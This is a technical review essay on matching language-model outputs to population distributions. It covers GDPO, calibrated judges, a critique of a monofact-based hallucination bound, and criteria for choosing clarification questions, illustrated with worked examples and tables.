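| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
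| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO increased the model's distance from the target distribution in all six cases, and GDPO reduced it. As DPO training continued, the model increasingly favoured the preferred reply in pairs that expressed the most common opinion, but the rejected reply in pairs that expressed the least common one. When Yao and colleagues trained with only one part of the GDPO loss, the belief part brought the distribution much closer to the target, but the preference part did not.

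The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so these values look large beside those of Chen and colleagues. On a single question, distances of 0.352 and 0.068 correspond to divergences of 0.124 and about 0.005. Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence of 0.017 corresponds to a distance of about 0.13, which is larger than 0.068.

The replies may not match the population even when the first token matches it well. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of replies from Pythia-2.8B with GDPO expressed the position the model had just output. In a second test, on star ratings and reviews of 692 films, GDPO again had the smallest distance of the three methods. However, it needs a separate model for each group and data in which people's positions are explicit.

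Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that models trained to match the distribution of human answers also did so on unseen questions from the same domain. Transfer to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related. Some models also lost other abilities in training, such as creative ones.

### Training judges to predict the split

A model judge has an easier task than an assistant because it only has to report how people's preferences split, not choose a reply. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues train judges to state this split. They use one method when each comparison has many votes and another when it has only one.

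For the first, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 comparisons and fine-tuned the judge to write the observed share as a number. For the second, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 comparisons and used reinforcement learning. If the judge states the probability q and the vote y is 1 or 0, the Brier reward is 1 − (q − y)². When the true share is p, the average reward is

1 − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

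The average reward is highest when q equals p, although the judge never sees p. If 60% of people prefer a reply, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 100% earns 0.60. The reward therefore favours an accurate forecast over a confident choice of the majority's reply, whereas rewarding a policy for pleasing people does the opposite. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily.

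The test set had 1,000 comparisons with ten votes each. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) against the vote shares and the expected calibration error (ECE):

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, MSE | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B, MSE | Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
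| Fine-tuning on ten votes | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest MSE for both models. The square root of the MSE, which gives the typical gap, fell from about 35 to 28 percentage points for Gemma and from about 43 to 30 for Qwen. These are still large errors, and noise in the ten votes adds at most 0.025 to the MSE. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the larger number of different comparisons. Their experiment can't confirm this because the training method changed along with the data.

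Temperature scaling did surprisingly well. For Gemma, adjusting a single constant gave a lower MSE than every trained version except the one with the Brier reward, so general overconfidence accounted for much of the original error. It also gave the lowest ECE, although the Brier-trained judge was closer to the vote shares. Researchers who measure only ECE, as they often do in work on overconfidence after preference training, could therefore choose the judge with the larger local errors.

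Judges also tend to favour the reply in a particular position, either first or second. Li and colleagues measured this by swapping the replies and comparing the probabilities for the same reply in the two orders. For untrained Qwen, these differed by 0.346 on average. If people's preferences don't depend on the order, the average local error, measured by TV, must be at least half this difference, or about 0.17. Training with the Brier reward reduced the difference to 0.096 and the lower bound to about 0.05.

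Most of this evidence comes from the votes of simulated personas. In a separate test with three human annotators per comparison, Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This result supports the judge's choice of the better reply but doesn't test whether its percentages are accurate.

### Is the population the right target?

A model that matches a population perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. SimBench includes general-knowledge questions, and a model can only get a perfect score on them by giving wrong answers as often as people do. If 70% of people believe the truth and 30% believe a falsehood, a model with the same 70/30 split has no error against the population but a TV distance of 0.30 from the truth. The population is therefore the wrong target for an assistant answering factual questions, because the person asking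 wants the truth.

This is an objection to using one target for every purpose, and it doesn't change the measured distance. "Is this claim true?" and "What share of people believe it?" are different questions, and a model can answer both correctly. A poor score on belief in conspiracies is a defect in a survey simulator but may be harmless in an assistant that answers in its own voice. Developers have to justify their choice of target separately, because the size of the error doesn't show which target to use. In GDPO, Yao and colleagues let the target be either the counted shares or a distribution that people set for fairness.

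The choice is also open when no answer is factually wrong. In the 60/40 example, always giving A satisfies the most people, but the other 40% never get the reply they want. Giving B 40% of the time divides the replies more evenly but satisfies fewer people overall. A model that predicts the 60/40 split exactly could follow either policy. Arguing that its replies should match the population therefore requires a premise about fairness or diversity, whereas the aim of accuracy is enough to justify matching it in a forecast.

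Even an accurate forecast may not be a good substitute for asking people. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing human participants with simulations could deprive marginalised communities of the chance to shape decisions that affect them. Models also tend to be less accurate for specific groups than for whole populations. On SimBench, the scores of the five leading models fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average for specific groups, and fell most for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

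## Can the global error vanish without asking questions?

Li and colleagues claim that training alone can't bring a language model's global error to zero, and they use this claim to motivate asking questions. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data:

Cal(π, p) ≥ MFR − Ale − 3e^(−m)/δ − √( 6 ln(6/δ) / N )

Here N is the number of training examples, and MFR is the monofact rate, which is the number of queries that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by N. Ale is the error rate, the average probability that the model gives to wrong answers. Li and colleagues call m a sparsity parameter and treat the last two terms as negligible. If the monofact rate is 0.30 and the model makes no errors, the global error is then at least about 0.30.

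A version of the claim is true for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. But Theorem 1 depends on an unstated assumption, and it gives no information about a model whose error rate is as high as the monofact rate.

### Why facts seen once matter

The monofact rate estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next query is absent from the training data. Suppose ten training examples give the birthdays of seven people. Three examples concern one person, two concern another, and the other five people appear once each. The monofact rate is 5/10, so we estimate that half of future queries will concern somebody new.

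We can see why this works by removing one of the ten examples. The other nine lack its query exactly when that query occurs only once. The monofact rate is therefore the share of examples that would have been new if they had come last. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who had the idea, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connected this estimate to false statements by language models. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's birthdays, so any date it gives is a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". Li and colleagues take their proof from the 2025 paper.

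### From recognising valid answers to generating them

The proof compares generating answers with the easier task of recognising whether a given answer is valid. Half of the test examples are valid answers drawn from the target, and half are wrong answers picked uniformly at random. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates. The language model serves as the classifier, accepting a date if it gives that date a probability above 1/364 and rejecting it otherwise.

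The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors in generation:

- If it accepts a wrong date, the model generates that date with a probability above 1/364. The date makes up only half of 1/364 of the test examples for that person, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- If it rejects valid answers, the target gives some total probability to the rejected answers. If the model gives them the same total, it must put nearly all of it on wrong answers, because each valid one that it rejects gets at most 1/364.

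The second step assumes that the two totals match. Kalai and colleagues subtract any difference between them, which gives

error rate ≥ 2 · misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − mismatch

The mismatch is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted answers and the total that the target gives to them. The ratio is the largest number of valid answers for any query divided by the smallest number of wrong answers for any query. With the correct date and "I don't know" as valid answers, it is 2/364, or about 0.005.

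For an unseen person, the misclassification rate averages 1/2 whatever the model does. The model's output can't depend on a birthday it hasn't seen, so we can treat the birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. A model that accepts no dates misclassifies every valid one, and valid dates make up half of the test. If it accepts more dates, it accepts more valid answers but also wrong ones at the same rate. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least roughly the missing mass, which the monofact rate estimates.

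Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps the calibration error small, because a model could otherwise improve its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. They conclude that the error rate must be high. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Li and colleagues rearrange the same inequality to conclude that the calibration error must be high if the error rate is low. But if pretraining keeps the calibration error small, as Kalai and colleagues argue, Li and colleagues' lower bound is close to zero for pretrained models.

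### When the bound is empty

Suppose 30% of queries ask for birthdays that are not in the training data. For every query, the target gives the correct date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. The monofact rate, which ignores "I don't know" replies, is then about 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.27. Two models match the target on all the other queries but differ on the unseen ones:

| Behaviour on unseen birthdays | Error rate | Theorem 1's bound, without the small terms | Global error in TV |
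|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a random date 90% of the time, otherwise abstains | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Always abstains | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The two models are equally far from the target, but the bound equals the true global error for the model that abstains and is uninformative for the model that guesses. The proof of Theorem 1 bounds only the mismatch on the accepted answers, which is 0 for the guessing model. Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can always make this mismatch exactly 0 while keeping the error rate close to the monofact rate. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't rule out a mismatch of 0.

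For the full TV, a short argument repairs the claim. The target gives no probability to wrong answers, so the model's probability of a wrong answer is a gap between the two distributions. The local error in TV is at least this gap, and averaging over queries gives Cal ≥ Ale. Replacing Ale by Cal in Theorem 1 can only lower the right-hand side, so

Cal ≥ MFR − Cal − small terms, and therefore Cal ≥ ½ (MFR − small terms)

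This guarantees a global error of about 0.135 for both models in the example, whatever their error rates.

A more direct calculation gives the whole monofact rate instead of half. If an unseen query has R equally likely answers, the model gives the correct one an average probability of at most 1/R. If the target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the local error in TV averages at least 0.9 − 1/R, or about 0.897 for birthdays. Multiplying this by the 30% of queries that are unseen gives 0.27, the true value for both models.

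Li and colleagues say that the relation in Theorem 1 also holds for JS. But when the small terms are negligible, the model that always abstains is a counterexample, because its global JS error is about 0.23 bits, less than the required 0.27. The inequality between TV and JS implies only a squared version of the relation. A global TV of at least 0.27 guarantees a global JS of at least 0.27²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.05 bits, while the halved bound guarantees only 0.013 bits.

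The two models also show that a minimum distance from the target doesn't imply a minimum rate of false statements, because abstaining removes every error without moving the model any closer to the target. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a system that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

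### The missing assumption

All of these bounds assume that the correct answers are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues explicitly assume that the correct answer to each query is drawn uniformly at random, independently of every other query. Li and colleagues' theorem omits this condition and is false without it. Suppose the training data consist of sums that each appear once, so the monofact rate is 1. A model that has learned addition can answer every new sum correctly. Its error rate and global error are then both 0, but the theorem would require a global error of about 1.

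The same problem arises with human preferences. Almost every pair of chatbot replies in a preference dataset is unique, so the monofact rate is close to 1. But preferences follow patterns, so a model can learn from some comparisons that people dislike rambling replies and apply this to others. And when some people choose each reply, neither is a wrong answer that the test could sample, so the theorem doesn't apply to the earlier example of a 70/30 belief and a 50/50 population. It is best suited to isolated facts such as birthdays, dissertation titles and what a stranger had for lunch.

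### How small the small terms are

The last term in Theorem 1 is about 0.076 for 5,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. It should come from Li and colleagues' Lemma 4, but that lemma has a different term:

6 ln(3N/δ) / √N

For the same values, this term is about 1.07. The monofact rate can't exceed 1, so the bound the proof supports is negative for every training set of this size. The term falls to 0.1 at about 1.2 million examples and to about 0.005 at a billion, so the problem affects small experiments much more than large training corpora.

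Both small terms in Theorem 1 are identical to those in a corollary by Kalai and Vempala. That corollary concerns text generated without prompts and uses a different measure of miscalibration, which pools statements with similar probabilities under the model. Li and colleagues don't derive these terms from their own lemmas. The first term is harmless if e^(−m) stands for the ratio of valid to wrong answers, because it is then larger than the proof requires.

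The value of 1.07 is also far larger than the sampling noise. The proof of Lemma 4 obtains two terms that add up to about 0.40 here, then replaces them with a simpler but larger expression. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most 0.617/N for any distribution, so with 5,000 examples the typical error is at most about 0.011. A bound with a term as small as 0.076 may well be true for arbitrary facts, but it needs a different proof.

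A larger corpus can also weaken Kalai and Vempala's bound. Their corollary assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that they have the same expected probability. Without the second assumption, one of the small terms in the bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version of the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

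### The experiment with film facts

Li and colleagues tested the relation on bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact, taken from the film database IMDb, listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A model trained on these lists picks the year based only on the genre, so it can easily combine parts of different true facts into a false one.

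To vary the monofact rate, they copied each fact a random number of times and then drew 5,000 training facts with replacement from the enlarged pool. The numbers of copies followed a Pareto law, with a few facts getting very many copies and most getting few. A heavier tail concentrates the training data on fewer facts, so fewer of them appear only once. As the monofact rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.8, the error rate and the entropy also rose, as did the calibration error in TV, which ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

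These results agree with the theorem but hardly test it. The calibration error was already about 0.5 when the monofact rate was about 0.2, far above any value the bound could require. The Pareto law also changes how concentrated the target is, which directly affects the entropy, so the three measures could rise together for reasons unrelated to unseen facts. The models also generated whole facts without a prompt, so the experiment measured one distance between two distributions over facts, whereas the theorem concerns an average over queries.

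Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, had used nearly the same design with 10,000 facts per run. The share of false facts rose from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%. They also held the monofact rate fixed and changed miscalibration by giving extra weight to some training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40%, and in fine-tuned language models the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Their intervention is a better test of the trade-off because it changes one quantity at a time. But they measured miscalibration in Kalai and Vempala's pooled sense, which can be 0 for a model that is far from the target on individual facts.

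### Balanced and unbalanced queries

Theorem 2 describes how the monofact rate depends on the query distribution. A query with probability µ_i appears exactly once in N independent draws with probability Nµ_i(1 − µ_i)^(N−1). Adding this up over all queries and dividing by N gives

E[MFR] = Σ µ_i (1 − µ_i)^(N−1) ≈ (1/N) Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i), with λ_i = Nµ_i

where λ_i is the expected number of times that query i appears. The function λe^(−λ) curves downwards below λ = 2 and upwards above it. If every query is expected at most twice, a less balanced distribution therefore gives a lower monofact rate. If every query is expected at least twice, a more balanced one does.

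Suppose there are ten possible queries. In the balanced distribution, each has a probability of 10%. In the unbalanced one, one query has 55% and the other nine have 5% each. The expected monofact rates are:

| Training examples | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.284 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

With two examples, the common query in the unbalanced distribution often appears twice, which leaves no monofacts. With 50, every query in the balanced distribution usually appears more than once, while some rare queries in the unbalanced one still appear only once. The theorem covers the first and last rows. In the middle rows, some queries in the unbalanced distribution are expected to appear more than twice and others less than twice, so neither of the theorem's conditions holds.

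Li and colleagues conclude that a model should start with unbalanced queries and move to balanced ones later. But changing the distribution also changes the weights in the global error, so a lower monofact rate may not help users. Suppose users ask all ten queries equally often. With two training examples, switching from balanced to unbalanced training lowers the monofact rate from 0.900 to 0.675, but the probability that a user's next query is missing from the training data rises from 81% to about 83%. The Good–Turing estimate applies to future queries only if they come from the same distribution as the training data.

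The proposed schedule also moves in the wrong direction. It samples queries in proportion to µ(x)^β and raises β from 1 to a maximum, typically between 2 and 5. An exponent above 1 makes common queries even more common. At β = 2, the query with a probability of 55% is sampled 93% of the time. To approach a balanced distribution, β would have to fall from 1 towards 0.

### What a dialogue changes

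The monofact rate is a property of the training data, so a conversation with a user doesn't change it, although Li and colleagues recommend interaction as a way to reduce it. Even if a dialogue cuts the global error to zero, Theorem 1 therefore can't explain the improvement.

A dialogue can still help. The proof of the lower bound requires the model's output to be independent of the unseen answer, and a reply from someone who knows the answer removes this independence. A search engine or a database does the same, and Kalai and Vempala mention consulting a database of facts as one remedy. The argument therefore supports getting missing facts from outside the model, whether from the user or from another source.

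Ambiguous requests are a better reason to ask questions. Suppose half of the people who type the same question mean one thing and half mean another. If the model assigns probability q to the first reading, its local error in TV is 1 − q for the first group and q for the second. The average is 0.5 for every q, so no belief based on the question alone can achieve a lower error. This minimum doesn't depend on the monofact rate, and more training data can't lower it because both groups type the same words. If the model can answer correctly under each reading, one reply from the user saying which they meant can bring the error to 0.

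## Why choose queries by local error?

The local error gives each query its own score, so an algorithm can rank the queries and choose which to ask next. The global error can't be used this way because it is one number for the whole model.

Li and colleagues propose asking the query with the largest local error because it "promises the greatest reduction in uncertainty once resolved". They infer this from their experiments, and neither of their two theorems addresses how to choose a query.

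Their second reason is that a clarification question, unlike an active learning query, only has to help the current user. The user can supply facts missing from the training data, such as private information or recent events, or clarify what a request means. The answer may be useless to other users, so an average over all queries is a poor measure of its value.

### What entropy misses

Many acquisition rules select the query on which the model's belief has the highest entropy. Suppose a model is given two yes/no questions. On question A, it assigns equal probability to yes and no, and the true answer is yes. On question B, it assigns yes a probability near 1, but the true answer is no.

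| Question | Belief in "yes" | True answer | Entropy (bits) | Local error in JS (bits) | Local error in TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Yes | 1.00 | 0.311 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% | No | 0.29 | 0.855 | 0.95 |

Entropy selects A, while local error selects B. Without help, the model would answer A correctly half the time and B only 5% of the time, so the answer to B would help more. A stated confidence of 95% also gives the user little reason to check the answer.

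Choosing queries by entropy can also waste votes on queries that the model already predicts perfectly. If a population splits evenly between two answers and the model's belief is 50/50, the local error is 0, but the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, so an entropy rule would keep collecting votes on this query.

A model can be confidently wrong about what a user means. In the request about the Indian "game minister", the user typed "present" but meant a past minister, the tenth. Li and colleagues' strategy selected the question of whether the user meant the current minister or a past one, which had an estimated error of 0.998. The wording gave the model good reason to expect the answer "the current one". If all its simulated replies were that answer, their entropy was 0, and an entropy rule would have ranked this question last.

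Entropy has one large practical advantage because it requires only the model's belief. The local error also requires the target, which an assistant normally doesn't have before it asks.

### When the rule lowers the global error

Suppose that the answer to a query removes the whole error at that query and changes nothing elsewhere. Before the question, the query contributes µ(x) · Cal_x to the global error, and afterwards it contributes 0. The gain is therefore

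gain(x) = µ(x) · Cal_x

The best query under this assumption is the one with the largest product, which may not have the largest local error. Suppose there are three queries:

| Query | Probability | Local error | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The global error is 0.33. Choosing by local error means asking the third query, which lowers the global error to 0.24. The weighted rule, which uses the product of weight and local error, selects the first query, which lowers the global error to 0.19. The query with the largest local error is the worst choice of the three because users rarely ask it. The two rules agree when all queries have the same weight. Many benchmarks weight their questions equally, so tests on them can't show a benefit from the weighted rule.

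The local rule is better if the aim is to limit the worst error. Asking the third query lowers the largest local error from 0.9 to 0.5, while asking the first leaves it at 0.9. A developer who worries about rare but serious mistakes could also include harm in the weights. If an error on the third query does ten times as much damage as an error on any other, its score rises from 0.09 to 0.90, and it ranks first under the weighted rule.

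It is reasonable to assume that one answer removes the whole error for a factual question with a reliable oracle, but not for a population target, because one person's answer is only one vote. Suppose the model's belief is 70/30 in favor of A, the population splits evenly, and the person asked picks A. If the model moved its belief to 100/0, its total variation distance (TV) from the population would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. Adopting the shares of 100 votes would leave an average error of about 0.04, which is better than 0.20 but worse than the error of a belief that was already within 0.02. The possible gain therefore depends on the number of votes as well as the local error.

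### When an answer informs other queries

An answer often changes the model's belief at more than one query. A model that learns that someone prefers a short reply to one prompt may predict the same preference on other prompts. The gain from asking x is then the fall in error summed over all queries:

gain(x) = Σ µ(x′) · [ Cal_x′ before asking x − Cal_x′ after asking x ]

Suppose the answer to the second query in the table also lets the model work out most of the third, cutting the third query's error from 0.9 to 0.3. Each of the other answers still corrects the error only on its own query. Asking the second query then gains 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, more than asking either of the others, but the local rule would pick the third query and the weighted rule would pick the first.

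Removing the largest local error can also increase the global error if the model generalises wrongly from the answer. For example, if learning the third answer raises the model's error on the first query from 0.2 to 0.35, the gain is 0.09 − 0.7 · 0.15, or about −0.015.

These effects matter even more when developers collect many labels before retraining the model. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) scored pairs of replies by how much an ensemble of small preference models disagreed about them. The highest-scoring pairs in a batch tended to be redundant, so the team added a second term to the score that favours prompts different from those already selected. With both terms, they needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles.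 Choosing queries by local error has the same problem, because the ten largest errors could all concern refusals of similar requests, and one or two labels might correct most of them.

The best query also depends on what the model is for. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want to predict which of two replies people prefer, for every pair in a dataset. They assume that all reward differences depend on one shared set of parameters, so a label on one pair improves the estimates for others. If the confidence interval for a reward difference lies entirely above zero, the preferred reply is already clear, however wide the interval is. They divide the uncertainty about each difference by the size of the difference, then distribute the labels to make the largest of these ratios as small as possible, which gives priority to pairs with nearly equal rewards.

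Choosing queries by local error can favor a pair where the model already predicts the right winner over one where it predicts the wrong winner. Suppose the model predicts that 95% of people prefer reply A on one pair, and the true share is 75%. On a second pair it predicts 51%, and the true share is 45%. The local errors are 0.20 and 0.06, so choosing by local error selects the first pair, even though the model is wrong about the winner only on the second. The first pair is the better choice for someone who needs accurate percentages, but the second is better for someone who only needs to know which reply most people prefer.

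In a conversation, only the user's request has weight in the global error. The user doesn't need the assistant to predict the answer to a clarification question, such as whether they meant a current or a past minister, because they already know it. The product µ(x) · Cal_x is therefore 0 for every clarification question, and asking one is useful only if the reply improves the belief at the original request.

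### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much a reply should reveal about what the assistant wants to know. It is the main alternative to local error for choosing clarification questions. According to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), the statistician Dennis Lindley first proposed it in 1956. Let g be the user's goal, or whatever else the assistant wants to learn, and let y be the reply to question x. The expected information gain is

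EIG(x) = H(g) − E_y[ H(g | y) ]

where H is entropy. This is the uncertainty about the goal before the question minus the average uncertainty after the reply. The same quantity can also be written as

EIG(x) = H(y) − E_g[ H(y | g) ]

The first term is the uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the goal. Both use the assistant's own belief about goals and replies. The disagreement score of Melo and colleagues uses the same formula, with the preference model's parameters in place of g.

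*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second form with a game of 20 Questions about famous people. For "Is this person European?", the reply has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80 bits. For "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?", the entropy is 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain. The second reply is almost as unpredictable as the first, but the player would learn almost nothing from it about who the person is.

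They also measured how much the second term helps. One language model asked questions to guess 100 targets in each of three categories, and another model answered. The table gives the share of targets that GPT-4o, an older model, guessed correctly. In "Unfiltered beliefs", the model's guesses at the target could contradict earlier replies. The full method removes such guesses.

| Category | Model simply asks a question | Highest entropy | Highest information gain | Information gain with unfiltered beliefs |
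|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 88% | 93% | 25% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 64% | 86% | 52% |
| Things | 34% | 49% | 64% | 19% |

Across 18 combinations of model and category, information gain had a success rate 13 percentage points higher than entropy on average. Each rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a single difference such as 93% against 88% is weak evidence, but all 18 differences favored information gain. In a test on film preferences, where replies are hard to predict even for someone who knows the user's taste, choosing questions by entropy was no better than letting the model simply ask a question.

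The last column shows that the belief matters even more than the formula. With unfiltered beliefs, GPT-4o still computed the full information gain, but it did worse on animals and things than when it simply asked questions.

### Surprising replies and useful replies

A reply that the model predicts badly may have no bearing on the final answer. Suppose the assistant must work out which minister the user means and whether to answer in English or Hindi. It gives 95% probability to the current minister, but the user means a past one. It gives the two languages equal probability, and the user wants Hindi. The assistant could also ask two irrelevant questions. One is whether the user is on a phone or a computer, and it wrongly gives 95% probability to a phone. The other is whether the user drinks tea or coffee, and it gives tea and coffee equal probability.

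The table compares four scores for these questions. The last column shows how much TV falls at the original request, assuming that the model takes the reply fully into account and that only the right minister in the right language counts as correct.

| Question | Entropy of the reply (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Local error in JS (bits) | Fall in TV at the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or past minister? | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.855 | 0.475 |
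| English or Hindi? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.311 | 0.025 |
| Phone or computer? | 0.29 | 0 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Tea or coffee? | 1.00 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |

The local error is equally large for the minister question and the phone question, so an assistant using the local rule might ask about the phone, which is useless. Choosing by information gain excludes both irrelevant questions, but the gain is higher for the language question than for the minister question. If the assistant can ask only one question, it will then probably answer in Hindi about the wrong person. With two questions, it could ask about both the minister and the language, and the order wouldn't matter.

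The formula for the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) shows why local error does not measure relevance. JS equals H(m) − ½H(π) − ½H(p), which has the same form as the second version of the information gain. Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide whether to draw a reply from the model's belief or from the target. The information that the reply gives about the coin toss is exactly the JS between the two distributions. The local error of a clarification question is therefore the information gained about whether a reply came from the model's imagined user or the real one, not about the user's goal.

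Information gain can miss the confident mistake because it can never exceed the entropy of the reply. The model gives the reply "a past one" a probability of only 5%. That reply carries log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, of surprise, but its low probability means it adds little to the average, so the entropy is only 0.29 bits. Information gain computed from an overconfident belief is therefore too low for the questions that would expose the overconfidence.

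Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, point out that the true information gain depends on what the person who set the task prefers, which the model doesn't know. They therefore treat all answers that satisfy the stated requirements as equally likely. The best yes/no question is then the one that splits these answers into two equal groups. In a guessing game about animals, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the replies so far and scored five possible questions against them. Treating the animals as equally likely led to better guesses than using the probabilities the model gave them.

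Choudhury and colleagues likewise found that models put too much probability on a few possibilities. They ask the model for a varied list of candidates, remove those that contradict earlier replies and give the rest equal probability. In the minister example, this would raise the probability of a past minister from 5% to 50% if the list contained one of each. The question about the minister would then score one bit. This method wouldn't help if the model never listed a past minister.

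*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) corrects for miscalibration with labelled examples instead. For each question, the method keeps the set of answers whose probability is above a threshold. It uses the labelled examples to choose a threshold at which the set contains the correct answer with a given frequency, such as 90%. The assistant then asks the question that should leave the smallest set on average. If a model is often wrong when it is confident, the threshold has to be low, and an answer with a probability of 5% may remain in the set.

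The last column of the table suggests a more direct rule, which is to ask the question that most reduces the local error at the original request. This rule accounts for both relevance and confident mistakes. For a target with one correct answer, the local error in TV is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer, so the best question is the one whose reply raises this probability most. But applying the rule requires knowing the correct answer in advance and predicting how the model will respond to each possible reply.

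Developers can meet the first requirement during training, when they know what the simulated user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes training a model to ask questions, with a positive reward when the exchange shifts probability towards the user's true goal. When the user has a single goal, this shift reduces local error at the request. The training can fail if the simulated user is too helpful. If the user reveals the goal in response to any question, even a generic question earns a high reward.

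Other methods compare entropies, which does not require knowing the correct answer. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, has several language models answer the request again, and picks the question after which their answers vary least. However, the answers also vary less if the reply leads all the models to the same wrong answer, so when entropy falls, the models have become more certain but may be no closer to the target.

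Another option is to replace the language model's belief during training. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes language models trained to imitate a separate Bayesian program, which chooses the puzzle question with the highest expected information gain under its own belief. This keeps language models' overconfidence out of the training examples, but the skill did not transfer to types of puzzle left out of training.

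### The Interactive Learning Strategy

Li and colleagues call their own method the Interactive Learning Strategy. Its inputs are the user's request, a query distribution µ, the target distribution p, the number of rounds T, the number of candidates M and a schedule β(t). The algorithm has these steps:

1. Start with the model's initial belief.
2. In round t, compute a sampling distribution q_t(x) = µ(x)^β(t) / Σ µ(x′)^β(t).
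3. Draw M candidate queries from q_t.
4. Compute the local error D_t(x) of each candidate.
5. Select the candidate with the largest error.
6. Ask the user this question and receive a reply drawn from the target.
7. Add the question and the reply to the prompt, which changes the model's belief.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until T rounds are over, then answer the original request.

Steps 2 and 3 differ from the experiments Li and colleagues describe, in which the model writes the candidates itself. It is prompted to write a fixed number of short questions, each about a different ambiguity, such as the person, the place or the time. Neither µ nor β appears in this prompt, so it isn't clear that the schedule had any effect on the results. Li and colleagues write that the schedule's exact shape is not critical, and leave a systematic comparison of schedules to future work.

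Step 4 takes the target as an input, although the purpose of asking is to learn it. The experiments solve this with a second model that knows the user's intent, but this creates a problem with irrelevant questions. The second model's prompt includes an instruction to reply that a question is not relevant if it doesn't help identify the intent. The first model, which simulates the user without knowing the intent, has no such instruction and would probably give an ordinary reply. If the assistant considered asking "Are you on a phone or a computer?", the first model's replies might all be "a phone" and the second model's "that isn't relevant". These have different meanings, so they would fall into separate groups and the estimated JS would be 1 bit, the maximum.

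An irrelevant question could therefore get a higher score than any useful one. The main safeguard is the prompt for generating candidate questions, which specifies that they should help clarify the request. The local rule depends on this prompt because its score doesn't measure relevance.

Step 5 ignores a query's weight and the effort of asking it. Ignoring the weight is harmless in a conversation with one user, but not when the aim is to lower global error. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking from the information gain. This penalty could reflect the length of the question or expected reply, though they keep it constant in their experiments. The maximum in step 5 is also sensitive to sampling noise.

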